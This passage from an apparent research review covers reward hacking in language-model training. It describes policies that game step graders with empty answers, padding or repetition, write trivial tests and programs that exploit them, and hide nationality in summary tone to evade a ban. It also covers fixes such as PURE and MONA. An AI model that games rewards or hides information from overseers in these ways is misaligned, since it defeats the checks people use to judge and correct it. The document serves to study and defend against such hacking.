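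Shihab and Afrin also retrained the Qwen grader on the cases they had found. In a matched comparison on new problems, the share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, but the worst remaining attack produced more than half the original rise. The attacks came from a short list of edits, but a policy in training can try many others.

### How far the result extends

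Tiwari's training runs used one small policy, two graders and very hard problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no AIME problems, so nearly all its rollouts are wrong and the grader can only rank one wrong solution above another. Low accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence against the graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) mentions that models of 7 and 16 billion parameters also failed to improve on the AIME in early reinforcement learning runs. The stronger evidence is that the graders' scores rose so much while accuracy stayed near zero.

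A larger policy does not prevent collapse. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on step scores collapsed after about 30 iterations and began giving empty or nearly empty answers, some just two line breaks. With a grader trained by a different method, the policy collapsed later, writing one step of reasoning and then stopping. Another variant of the grader led the policy to put its whole solution into one long step, so the grader gave the solution a single score instead of grading each step of the reasoning.

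Some policies trained this way keep writing at length. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on process rewards often contradicted itself, even though each part of its reasoning looked plausible.

Training on a reward for the working can succeed, however, if the reward is accurate. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could score explanations exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter policy explains the decision by naming the features behind it. With only 124,416 possible requests, the researchers could work out which features really mattered. Training on this exact score raised the quality of explanations on new cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

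They also trained the policy on a looser reward, which depended only on whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers this reward. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. The looser reward reached 0.940 while the exact quality fell to 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues had tested the looser reward on prepared explanations before training. It ranked the worse of two explanations higher about 21% of the time, and most of its errors were scores that were too high. These measurements correctly predicted hacking, though the damage varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and settings. Such a test takes much less compute than a failed training run, but it requires examples whose true quality is known, including padded ones.

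### Reasoning models and DeepSeek's verdict

Step graders can also fail when no policy has trained against them. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen grader to guide models as they answered questions. At each step the model wrote five possible continuations, and the program kept the one the grader scored highest. They tested four standard mathematics models and three reasoning models, which write long working with false starts and self-checks before they answer.

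Across three benchmarks, the grader improved all 12 results for the standard models but lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models. The drops ranged from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and the smallest could be due to chance. The ninth result rose from 24% to 41.5%, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that the grader consistently fails to help reasoning models.

Dontsov and colleagues think the grader reacts to the unfamiliar style of these models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found 50 patterns that were more active on reasoning models' text. Forty of them responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose the patterns for how well they distinguish reasoning models' text from other text, whether or not they affect the score.

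They also found that a simple linear formula could predict much of the final score for reasoning models' text from the second of the grader's 28 layers, but the early layers predicted almost nothing for standard solutions. The grader may therefore be scoring reasoning models' text largely on surface features, although the study covers only one grader.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using step graders in large-scale training. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the process.

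DeepSeek's researchers report no measurements to support this verdict, and they say their failures do not prove the method cannot work. They found step graders good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search. This fits the evidence that choosing among solutions puts less pressure on a grader than training does.

DeepSeek's objection about hacking applied to all learned reward models, including step graders. For mathematics, code and logic, it avoided them and used programs to check the results. With this reward, its R1-Zero model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during a run of 10,400 updates. For general conversation, the company used preference reward models, but only in the last 400 updates of a 1,700-update run, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

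For proofs, DeepSeek later accepted the cost of retraining a learned grader, in DeepSeekMath-V2.

### What simple output checks would catch

Three simple checks could have run alongside these graders. A minimum-content check requires some working and a final answer. A relevance check tests whether the response addresses the particular question, and a variety check compares responses to different prompts. The table gives each check's likely result, based on the outputs the researchers describe.

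| Failure | Minimum content | Relevance | Variety across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Empty answers | Catches them | Catches them | Catches them |
| One step, then nothing | Catches it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Padded explanations | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them |
| Fluent wrong solutions | Misses them | Misses them | Misses them |

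The stock opening sentence is easy to detect, but a check has to catch it before every rollout in a group consists of it. Tiwari's policy reached the maximum reward within 100 updates. Withholding the reward from the first few rollouts that stopped after that sentence would have removed their advantage while the policy was still attempting the problems.

A minimum length alone is a weak version of the content check, because a policy can reach it with filler. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, used rising length thresholds to prevent this kind of collapse. To block filler, it also gave zero reward to text with more than five line breaks in a row.

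Even without filler, a policy could restate the question and define some symbols. That text would be relevant, different for every prompt and free of errors, and the stress tests suggest that the Qwen grader often scores restatements highly. Requiring a final answer is more useful, because the grader can mark an answer wrong.

Padded explanations are harder to catch. In the runs of Arunkumar and colleagues, explanations named more features while their word counts stayed unremarkable, so a length check would have missed the padding. Counting the features would have revealed it, but only someone who already suspected that kind of padding would have had a reason to count them.

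The fluent wrong solutions from the Skywork run would probably pass all three checks, since they are long, address the question and differ from one problem to the next. A judge asked whether they are plausible would have to find the mathematical error, which the step grader had already failed to do. But AIME problems have known whole-number answers, so a program that compares final answers would reject these solutions.

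## Combining step scores with checked answers

A program that compares final answers would have given the stock sentence no reward, and a step grader can mark down a lucky guess that such a program accepts. Training on both therefore makes sense. The simplest way is to add every step's score to the verified reward for the answer, but this lets the model hack the reward in a new way.

### Repeating correct but needless steps

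Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used such a sum to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems. They labelled the grader's training steps by sampling, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the reward for a solution was:

total reward = 5 × (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) + sum of the step scores

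The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Plug numbers into formula", which scored 0.94. It then wrote single words and emoji. These scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but every one added to the total, which reached 146.42.

The verified reward could not prevent padding, because a right answer earns 5 points whether or not the solution is padded. Padding can also earn more points than a right answer, since six extra steps scored at 0.9 each add 5.4 points. The starting model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, and training on the verified reward alone raised this to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and fell further in later passes.

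Some common remedies did not work either. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps at the end, copies of a middle step, or copies of the last sentence. Even with a fixed penalty per step, the padded solutions scored higher than the original in all three tests. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, because copies of a high-scoring step raise the average. Rescaling the scores within each group, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline in accuracy, which fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

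### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two formulas that limit what a solution can gain from its steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

step reward under Clip = min(step score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.6 gets −0.3. No step can get more than zero, so a needless step never raises the total, and lowers it if the step scores below the threshold. The drawback is that a response with hardly any steps also gets zero, the highest possible total, so only the verified reward makes the problem worth attempting.

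The second formula, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the verified reward already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the calculation is:

| Step | Score | Reward under Delta | Sum from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 |
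| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The formula ignores the last step's score. Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total equals the first step's score. The last column matters because a step's credit includes the rewards of all later steps. Under Delta, the credit for every step but the last equals that step's own score, no matter how many steps follow.

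Both formulas stopped the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with the two combined, compared with 30.6% for the verified reward alone. On MATH, the combination beat the verified reward for five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, and did worse for the sixth. The formulas therefore made the step scores safe to use, but adding the scores improved accuracy little over the verified reward alone.

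### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues argue in *Stop Summation* (NeurIPS 2025) that summing step scores is the main cause of reward hacking with step graders. They point out that developers who use a step grader to choose among finished solutions usually compare each solution's lowest step score. Their training method, PURE, also judges a solution by its lowest step score.

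PURE gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. The earlier steps receive that score because they led to the worst step, while later steps cannot change the lowest score. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a related rule for mathematics, in which every step after the first error scores zero.

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, and then adds up the results as usual:

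weight of step i = exp(−score of i / T) / sum over all steps j of exp(−score of j / T)

The constant T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1, which gives a step scoring 0.2 about 1,100 times the weight of one scoring 0.9, so the sum is close to the lowest score.

In one of their rollouts, the policy spent three steps planning and six carrying out the plan, with mistakes. The planning steps scored well and the faulty ones badly. When the step scores were summed, the update made the planning more likely and the faulty attempt less likely, which taught the policy to plan without solving anything. When the minimum was used instead, the update made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

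The next table applies these rules to three responses. The first has four sound steps that score 0.9 each and reach the right answer. The second adds four restatements that also score 0.9 each. The third is a single empty step that scores 0.99.

| Rule | Four sound steps | With four restatements | One empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Clip, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
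| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Sum, plus 1 for a right answer | 4.6 | 8.2 | 0.99 |
| Minimum, plus 1 for a right answer | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.99 |

Summing the step scores favours padding, with or without the verified reward. Taking the minimum removes the gain from padding but ranks the empty step first. Adding 1 to the minimum for a right answer gives the right order, with both real solutions well ahead of the empty step.

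When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at the 25th update, even with verified rewards added. When they used the minimum step score and no verified rewards, the policy improved until about the 270th update, then began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. They explain that the grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it cannot distinguish a "Thank you." that harmlessly opens an answer from one that is the entire answer.

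Even with the minimum step score, an implementation detail could bring back reward hacking. In one variant, the trainer subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts at every step, so a ten-step solution lost that amount ten times and a one-step solution lost it only once. The policy learned to avoid the double line breaks that separated steps and wrote each solution as one long step.

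### How far a few checked answers go

Cheng and colleagues then kept the step scores on every training problem and added verified rewards on a randomly chosen tenth of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, including AMC23, a set of 40 problems from an American school contest.

| Reward | Training problems with a checked answer | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 |
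|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Verified reward only | about 8,000 | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Minimum step score only | none | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Minimum step score and verified reward | about 800 | 53.3% | 82.5% |

The combination did best with a tenth of the answers, but 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over the verified reward alone came from AMC23, where the difference was nine problems. The two rewards were nearly level on the other four benchmarks. The researchers also reported the best saved version from each run. The advantage is more believable because the combination also led on two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and most of those gains came from outside AMC23.

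It is not obvious why a tenth should be enough, because an empty step still has the better score on the other nine tenths. The policy cannot tell which problems have a checked answer, however, so what matters is the average. In the example above, the empty step gains 0.09 on every problem and loses 1 on a tenth of them, provided that a real attempt would have been right. The average loss of 0.10 is only just larger than the gain. In general, a real attempt has the higher average reward when:

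share of problems checked × chance that a real attempt is right × size of the verified reward > score advantage of the empty answer

If the policy solved only half the problems, the left side would be 0.05 and the empty step would earn more reward. This calculation is simplified, because PURE's scores vary from problem to problem and training does not simply follow the average. But it suggests that checking only a tenth of the answers is not safe for every task, and that hard problems need more checking or a larger reward for a right answer.

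### Rewarding the working only when the answer is right

Step scores can also be kept away from wrong answers altogether. Posterior-GRPO, the coding method mentioned earlier, does this, and its developers now call it consistency-gated GRPO. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a grader to score the reasoning that a model writes before its program, and added this score to the reward only if the program passed every test:

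reward = format + tests passed (1 or 0) + reasoning score, if all tests passed

The table compares this rule with plain addition for four programs, leaving out the format term. The advantages are in brackets.

| Program | Tests | Reasoning score | Plain addition | Only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.8 | 1.8 (+0.75) | 1.8 (+1.00) |
| B | Pass | 0.4 | 1.4 (+0.35) | 1.4 (+0.60) |
| C | Fail | 0.9 | 0.9 (−0.15) | 0 (−0.80) |
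| D | Fail | 0.1 | 0.1 (−0.95) | 0 (−0.80) |

Plain addition barely discourages program C, which fails but has reasoning that the grader scores highly. If all four programs failed, C would have the highest reward and training would encourage it. The conditional rule gives every failed program the same reward, so a high reasoning score cannot make up for a failed test. It still gives A a higher reward than B, while the two would get equal rewards from a verified reward alone.

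In the experiment, plain addition pushed the reasoning score close to its maximum of 1.0 within 50 updates while coding performance stalled. A softer rule, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. Over the full run, the strict rule brought a 7-billion-parameter model to an average of 58.5% on coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% without the reasoning score. On 219 pairs of better and worse reasoning, the grader scored the better one higher only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so a mediocre grader can evidently still help when it only ranks programs that already work.

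*Beyond Correctness (2025)* reports a similar problem in mathematics, where adding average step scores to the verified reward lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 35.3% for a small model and from 49.9% to 47.3% for a larger one. The paper's method, PROF, instead uses the step scores to filter rollouts, and it outperformed the verified reward alone on both models.

Under the conditional rule, the policy learns nothing from the steps when every rollout is wrong, which happens on the hard problems where partial credit would be most useful. *RLPF* (2026) keeps some partial credit by rewarding programs in tiers. A failed program can earn up to 0.10, depending on how far it ran, and every correct program earns at least 0.15. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead centres the step scores of wrong solutions, which removes the grader's general tendency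 to score them too high. The scores can then rank wrong solutions against each other without raising the rewards of all of them.

The same kind of condition can protect other bonuses, such as a variety bonus given only to good answers. This protection depends on the check, because a program that passes by tampering with its tests would receive both the verified reward and the reasoning score.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

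Researchers in reinforcement learning call an extra reward that guides a learner towards the main one a shaping reward. They have long known that some forms of shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two such forms to step graders. The simpler one subtracts the solution's own average:

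step reward = step score − average step score in the same solution

These rewards always add up to zero, so the total for a solution is its verified reward, and neither padding nor an empty answer gains anything. The step scores still affect training by moving credit between steps. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The average is 0.75, so the step rewards are +0.15, +0.15, −0.45 and +0.15. Summing the step rewards from each step to the end gives credits of 0, −0.15, −0.30 and +0.15, with the weak third step lowest. The trainer must credit steps separately, because plain GRPO gives a whole response one advantage and would use only the zero total.

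The other form compares solutions to the same question. It raises the total score of every correct solution to the same value and caps the total for each wrong one slightly below that value.

Forbes and colleagues tested the formulas on an existing set of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. They looked for mistakes where a right solution's total fell short of the best for its question, or where a wrong solution had the best total.

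| Reward | Right but below the best | Wrong but with the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores and verified reward | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| Either new formula | 0% | 0% |

Delta's errors probably come from the first step's score, which stays in its total. A wrong solution with a good first step gets 0 + 1 = 1, and a right solution with a bad first step gets 1 − 1 = 0. The zeros in the last row follow from the algebra, so the test confirms that the formulas behave as proved. The researchers did not train a policy with these formulas, and a reward with the right optimum can still make learning slow or unstable.

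Shaping that preserves the best policy also preserves a flaw in the verified reward. A right answer from nonsensical working, like the face-mask solution in DeepMind's study, gets the same total reward as a right answer from sound working. Shaping may steer the policy away from the nonsensical step during training, but this isn't guaranteed. The conditional rule in Fan and colleagues' work gives the sound solution a higher reward, but it relies on the grader to identify that solution as sound.

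### Penalties for loops and missing answers

A developer who knows the likely faults can also write them into the reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, did this for a 2025 AIME problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two cases with 67 and 51 solutions. Both include (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

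A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each response for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. Later milestones were worth more to encourage the policy to continue. Fixed rules then overrode or reduced the judge's score. A response that went in circles without reaching the right answer lost 0.3, one without a final answer in the required box lost 0.5, and the reward could not fall below zero.

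| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answer of 117 | 1.0 |
| Answer of 118 | 0.6 |
| First four milestones, another answer | 0.35 |
| First four milestones, another answer, going in circles | 0.05 |
| First four milestones, no boxed answer | 0 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the verified reward alone raised this to 10.2%, and training on the detailed reward raised it to 92.2%. Partial credit can therefore lead a policy to a solution it rarely finds by itself. But the researchers trained and tested on the same problem, used milestones written for it, and knew which wrong answer to expect. Few training sets could have such detailed rules for every problem.

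Another run shows a risk of generous partial credit. Clay and colleagues first trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer, then trained it on the detailed reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but none of its 128 test answers was right. A response gets 0.6 for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, so the model was earning only partial credit.

Loops are also hard to define in a program. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in one PURE run, training collapsed at the 365th update, although a tenth of the problems had verified rewards. From the 361st update, some responses with correct answers were very long and repetitive, and the answer checker accepted them. The researchers tried withholding the verified reward when a text-matching program found heavy repetition, but this helped little because the policy learned to repeat itself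 in different words.

A language model can check whether one text repeats another's meaning rather than its wording. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model this way to train a critic, a model that compares two responses, writes criticisms and picks the better response. A critic can guess the right verdict half the time, so they added a reward for criticisms that matched those written by people, and gave it only when the verdict was right.

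They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human criticisms that the critic also made. The critic learned to list as many criticisms as possible. They then used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the critic's criticisms that match human ones. During longer training, the critic began to repeat criticisms, and its reward for criticisms rose while its verdicts got worse.

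Wang and colleagues responded by changing the instructions for the language model that measures the match. It now first checks whether the critic makes the same point several times. If so, it skips the comparison and gives a score of zero, even if the point is correct. This check should be harder to evade by rewording than a text match, but it depends on the scoring model's judgement to recognise repetition.

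### When no answer can be checked

Clip, Delta and the minimum use only step scores, so they can limit the gain from padding in tasks that have no answer key, but they give the model no incentive to do the task. Without a verified reward, the minimum ranks the empty step first, Clip scores it the same as a sound solution, and the shaping formula that subtracts the average gives every response a total of zero. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used PURE's step scores alone, and concluded that the minimum delays it but does not prevent it.

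*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* suggests that consistency requirements, feedback from tools or learned evaluators could replace checked answers. The critic experiments give some evidence about learned evaluators. Wang and colleagues had human criticisms for only part of their data, so they trained another model to predict the reward on the rest. Retraining this model as the critic changed gave better results than keeping it frozen. When they dropped the check on the verdict for the data without human criticisms and relied on the predicted reward alone, one critic improved slightly, from 55.5% to 55.8% across seven benchmarks, but another fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, including a drop from 52.0% to 35.6% on one benchmark.

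People could also grade a random sample of responses, much as PURE used answers for a tenth of its problems. The earlier inequality gives a rough estimate of how many they would need to grade. If people graded 2% of responses and a good one earned 1 point, a real attempt would gain at most 0.02 on average, too little to offset the empty step's advantage of 0.09. Raising the reward to 5 points would raise the maximum gain to 0.10, but the policy would then depend heavily on a few human grades, and any mistake in them would count five times as much.

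## Approving each action without rewarding its later results

When a task has no answer key, a developer may have to rely on the model being trained for part of the grading. For example, a model that writes programs might first write the tests that its program has to pass. If training rewards the model for passing, it can earn more reward by writing easy tests. Scoring the tests as a separate step does not prevent this, because trainers normally credit each step with the rewards that follow it as well as its own.

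Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), which does not reward an action for its later results. An overseer, either a person or a model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. The trainer bases the reward only on that judgement and the action's immediate result.

### Ought's proposal to supervise process

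The research organisation Ought (2022) had argued for something similar, using the example of an AI adviser for business decisions. Supervising outcomes means training the adviser on the returns that followed its decisions, so it learns actions that look good in hindsight. Ought favoured supervising the process, where the adviser is trained on actions that look good to a human supervisor before their results are known. The supervisor can use AI tools to examine the actions.

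Ought gave two reasons for preferring to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. The outcomes of some tasks, such as forecasting the long-term effects of vaccines, are expensive or impossible to collect, and a system has no incentive to game an outcome measure that training does not use. Ought also admitted that training a whole system on a final measure can almost always improve that measure, which tempts developers away from supervising process. A commenter on Ought's post objected that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome well.

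In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said that some people originally used "process supervision" to mean exactly MONA, but that the term now usually means scoring individual steps while still training on the sum of the scores.

### The term that MONA removes

The two objectives for choosing action i are:

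ordinary training: rᵢ + E[γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + … + all later rewards]

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here r is the reward for an action, a is the overseer's approval of it, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. MONA removes everything in the square brackets and adds the approval. In practice, the trainer collects complete rollouts, splits them into single actions, and updates the policy on each action as if the task had ended there.

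The Delta formula for mathematical solutions also excludes later step scores from a step's credit, but the verified reward for the final answer still counts toward every step's credit.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. This excludes sampled labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on final answers. Approving a step also differs from judging it correct. A test that supplies an already sorted list and expects the same list back is correct, but passing it is weak evidence that a program can sort. A grader that checks only correctness would accept this test, while an overseer thinking about the rest of the task should mark it down.

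### Easy tests and the programs that pass them

For their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used 649 simple programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The policy was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by calling it a "bad programmer" in the prompt and telling it to write an incorrect solution.

Each rollout had two actions. First, the policy wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model judged them, giving a test 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. Its instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the problem. Given the problem and its own tests, the policy then wrote a program. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character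 of code. The reward for the tests was weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

The researchers trained ten policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests.

At first, both kinds of policy wrote tests that were correct but rather narrow, and programs full of obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 updates the programs were better, but the two kinds of policy had begun to write different tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, a policy under ordinary training tested only single words and the empty string, while a MONA policy also tested whole sentences and single letters.

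By about 500 updates, ordinary training had produced clear reward hacking. When asked to sort a list, the policy wrote the same test ten times, with the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The length penalty gave this program a slightly higher reward than a correct one, because calling Python's sorting function takes eight more characters, which reduces the reward by 0.016. Later the policy converged on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA policy sorted the list. The ordinary policies scored higher than the MONA policies on the reward used in training, but lower on separate, high-quality tests.

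A made-up example shows how the credit works. Suppose the judge gives ten varied tests 1.0 and ten copies of an easy test 0.8, because the repetition looks odd. After weighting, these become 0.10 and 0.08. The policy's program passes 70% of the varied tests and all the easy ones. Leaving out the length penalty and the minor terms:

| Tests | Own reward | Program's reward | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
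|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

MONA favours varied tests over the easy ones that ordinary training encourages. The judge only has to rate easy tests slightly lower, without working out why the policy would write them.

If the judge scored easy and thorough tests equally, MONA would give the policy no incentive to prefer either. Filan pressed this point, since easy tests are correct and the judge was supposed to check correctness. Lindner replied that the judge probably gave thorough tests higher scores anyway, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. The judge's instructions describe its final score as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests, which may have helped. The experiment is therefore good evidence for cutting off later rewards, but it does not show that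 judging correctness alone would be enough.

An output check that counted distinct tests would also have caught the ten copies. But it would have accepted ten different lists that were all already sorted, and a program that does nothing would still pass those tests.

### Hacks that need several actions

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it takes two or more actions and no single one is enough. For example, writing easy tests brings little reward until the policy writes a program that exploits them. Ordinary training also credits the tests with the reward that the program earns, so the policy learns both steps. Under MONA, the preparatory step has to earn approval on its own merits, and it often looks strange or pointless to an overseer who does not know its purpose.

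The other two experiments gave the same result. In one, a policy summarised invented loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. Nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Since right decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, the best average reward without nationality was 0.4. With ordinary training, the policy exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. With MONA, the policy came close to 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

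In the other experiment, a policy moved around a small grid and was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the policy could block the camera with a box and then push in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that the policy hacked in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. This confirms the published contrast, but it comes from DeepMind's released data, not a new run of the experiment. DeepMind also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned to stop. MONA can therefore remove a hack the policy already knows, as well as make it less likely to find one.

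### Hacks that fit into one action

MONA leaves the immediate reward in place, so a policy can still exploit it. In the coding experiment, some policies wrote programs that checked for each test's input and returned the expected output. The length penalty made this not worthwhile. If each of ten special cases takes 30 characters, they reduce the reward by 0.6, while passing every test adds only 1.

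When a whole response is a single action, MONA has no later reward to remove. Lindner pointed out that the usual preference training for chatbots already works this way, because people rate one response at a time. MONA therefore doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering its users, and it would not have lowered the perfect score that a step grader gave to one stock sentence. These cases need a better grader or a separate output check.

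The argument for MONA is that hacks within one action are easier to handle, because a single action gives the policy fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less opportunity to reach situations that people do not understand. The developer can also choose how much counts as one action. In Lindner's example, an agent (a model that acts on its own) is doing a research task. The developer could stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result.

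When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described the method in a blog post, also called *MONA*, a reader asked whether the policy would just learn actions that please the judge but achieve nothing. Shah gave the example of booking a restaurant. An inattentive judge might approve a click on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve going back, so the policy would be inefficient but not useless. Shah also suggested showing the judge the immediate result of each action. These points address occasional mistakes, but they are less reassuring about a judge with a consistent weakness, such as the graders that passed unsound proofs, because the policy could exploit that weakness at every action.

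### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA's drawback is that the policy may not learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who made the same mistake would have discouraged the move.

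Training on approval does not limit the policy to what the overseer could do. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert would earn after the action, a perfectly trained MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. Lindner argued that people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of. Filan was less sure how far this ability extends. Lee and the commentators did not dismiss Move 37, but some openings discovered by Go programs make sense to people only after about ten more moves. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to measure how far it could surpass its overseer.

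A compromise is to reward each action for its results over the next few actions and rely on approval to account for later effects. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon made up for errors in the approval, but the hack returned once the horizon was long enough to cover blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. Lindner recalled that, with imperfect approval, horizons of roughly five to 15 actions were safe. A developer would not normally know the upper limit of the safe range, because it depends on how many actions an undiscovered hack takes.

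A longer horizon does not always raise the total reward either. Consider two paths, without any approval:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

A policy that maximizes only the next reward takes the upper path and earns 91 in total. A policy that maximizes the sum of the next two rewards takes the lower path, where that sum is +9 rather than −9, and loses 91 in total. The example is contrived, but it rules out a proof that looking further ahead always earns more.

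Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually detect and fix.

### When the approval lets the outcome back in

An overseer who predicts results too well can undo the protection. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judgement of each summary with the reward that a separate, fixed model earned by deciding from that summary. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed model responded to it. A prediction market could fail the same way. Traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high reward and bid up its price, without telling the overseer that the reason is hidden nationality.

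Filan raised a related objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. A human overseer also imagines the future, and may approve an action because the imagined result looks good, even if the policy would reach it by bad means. Filan concluded that MONA is safe if the overseer does not foresee the high reward, or foresees it and sees what is wrong with it. The danger is that the overseer foresees the reward but not the bad means of reaching it. Lindner accepted that a policy could score well this way, but thought training was unlikely to find such a policy and expected this case to be rarer than the other two. The team has no proof of this, and their experiments with errors in the approval used random noise, which Lindner called fairly benign. A consistent bias towards actions that set up a hack would be a harder test.

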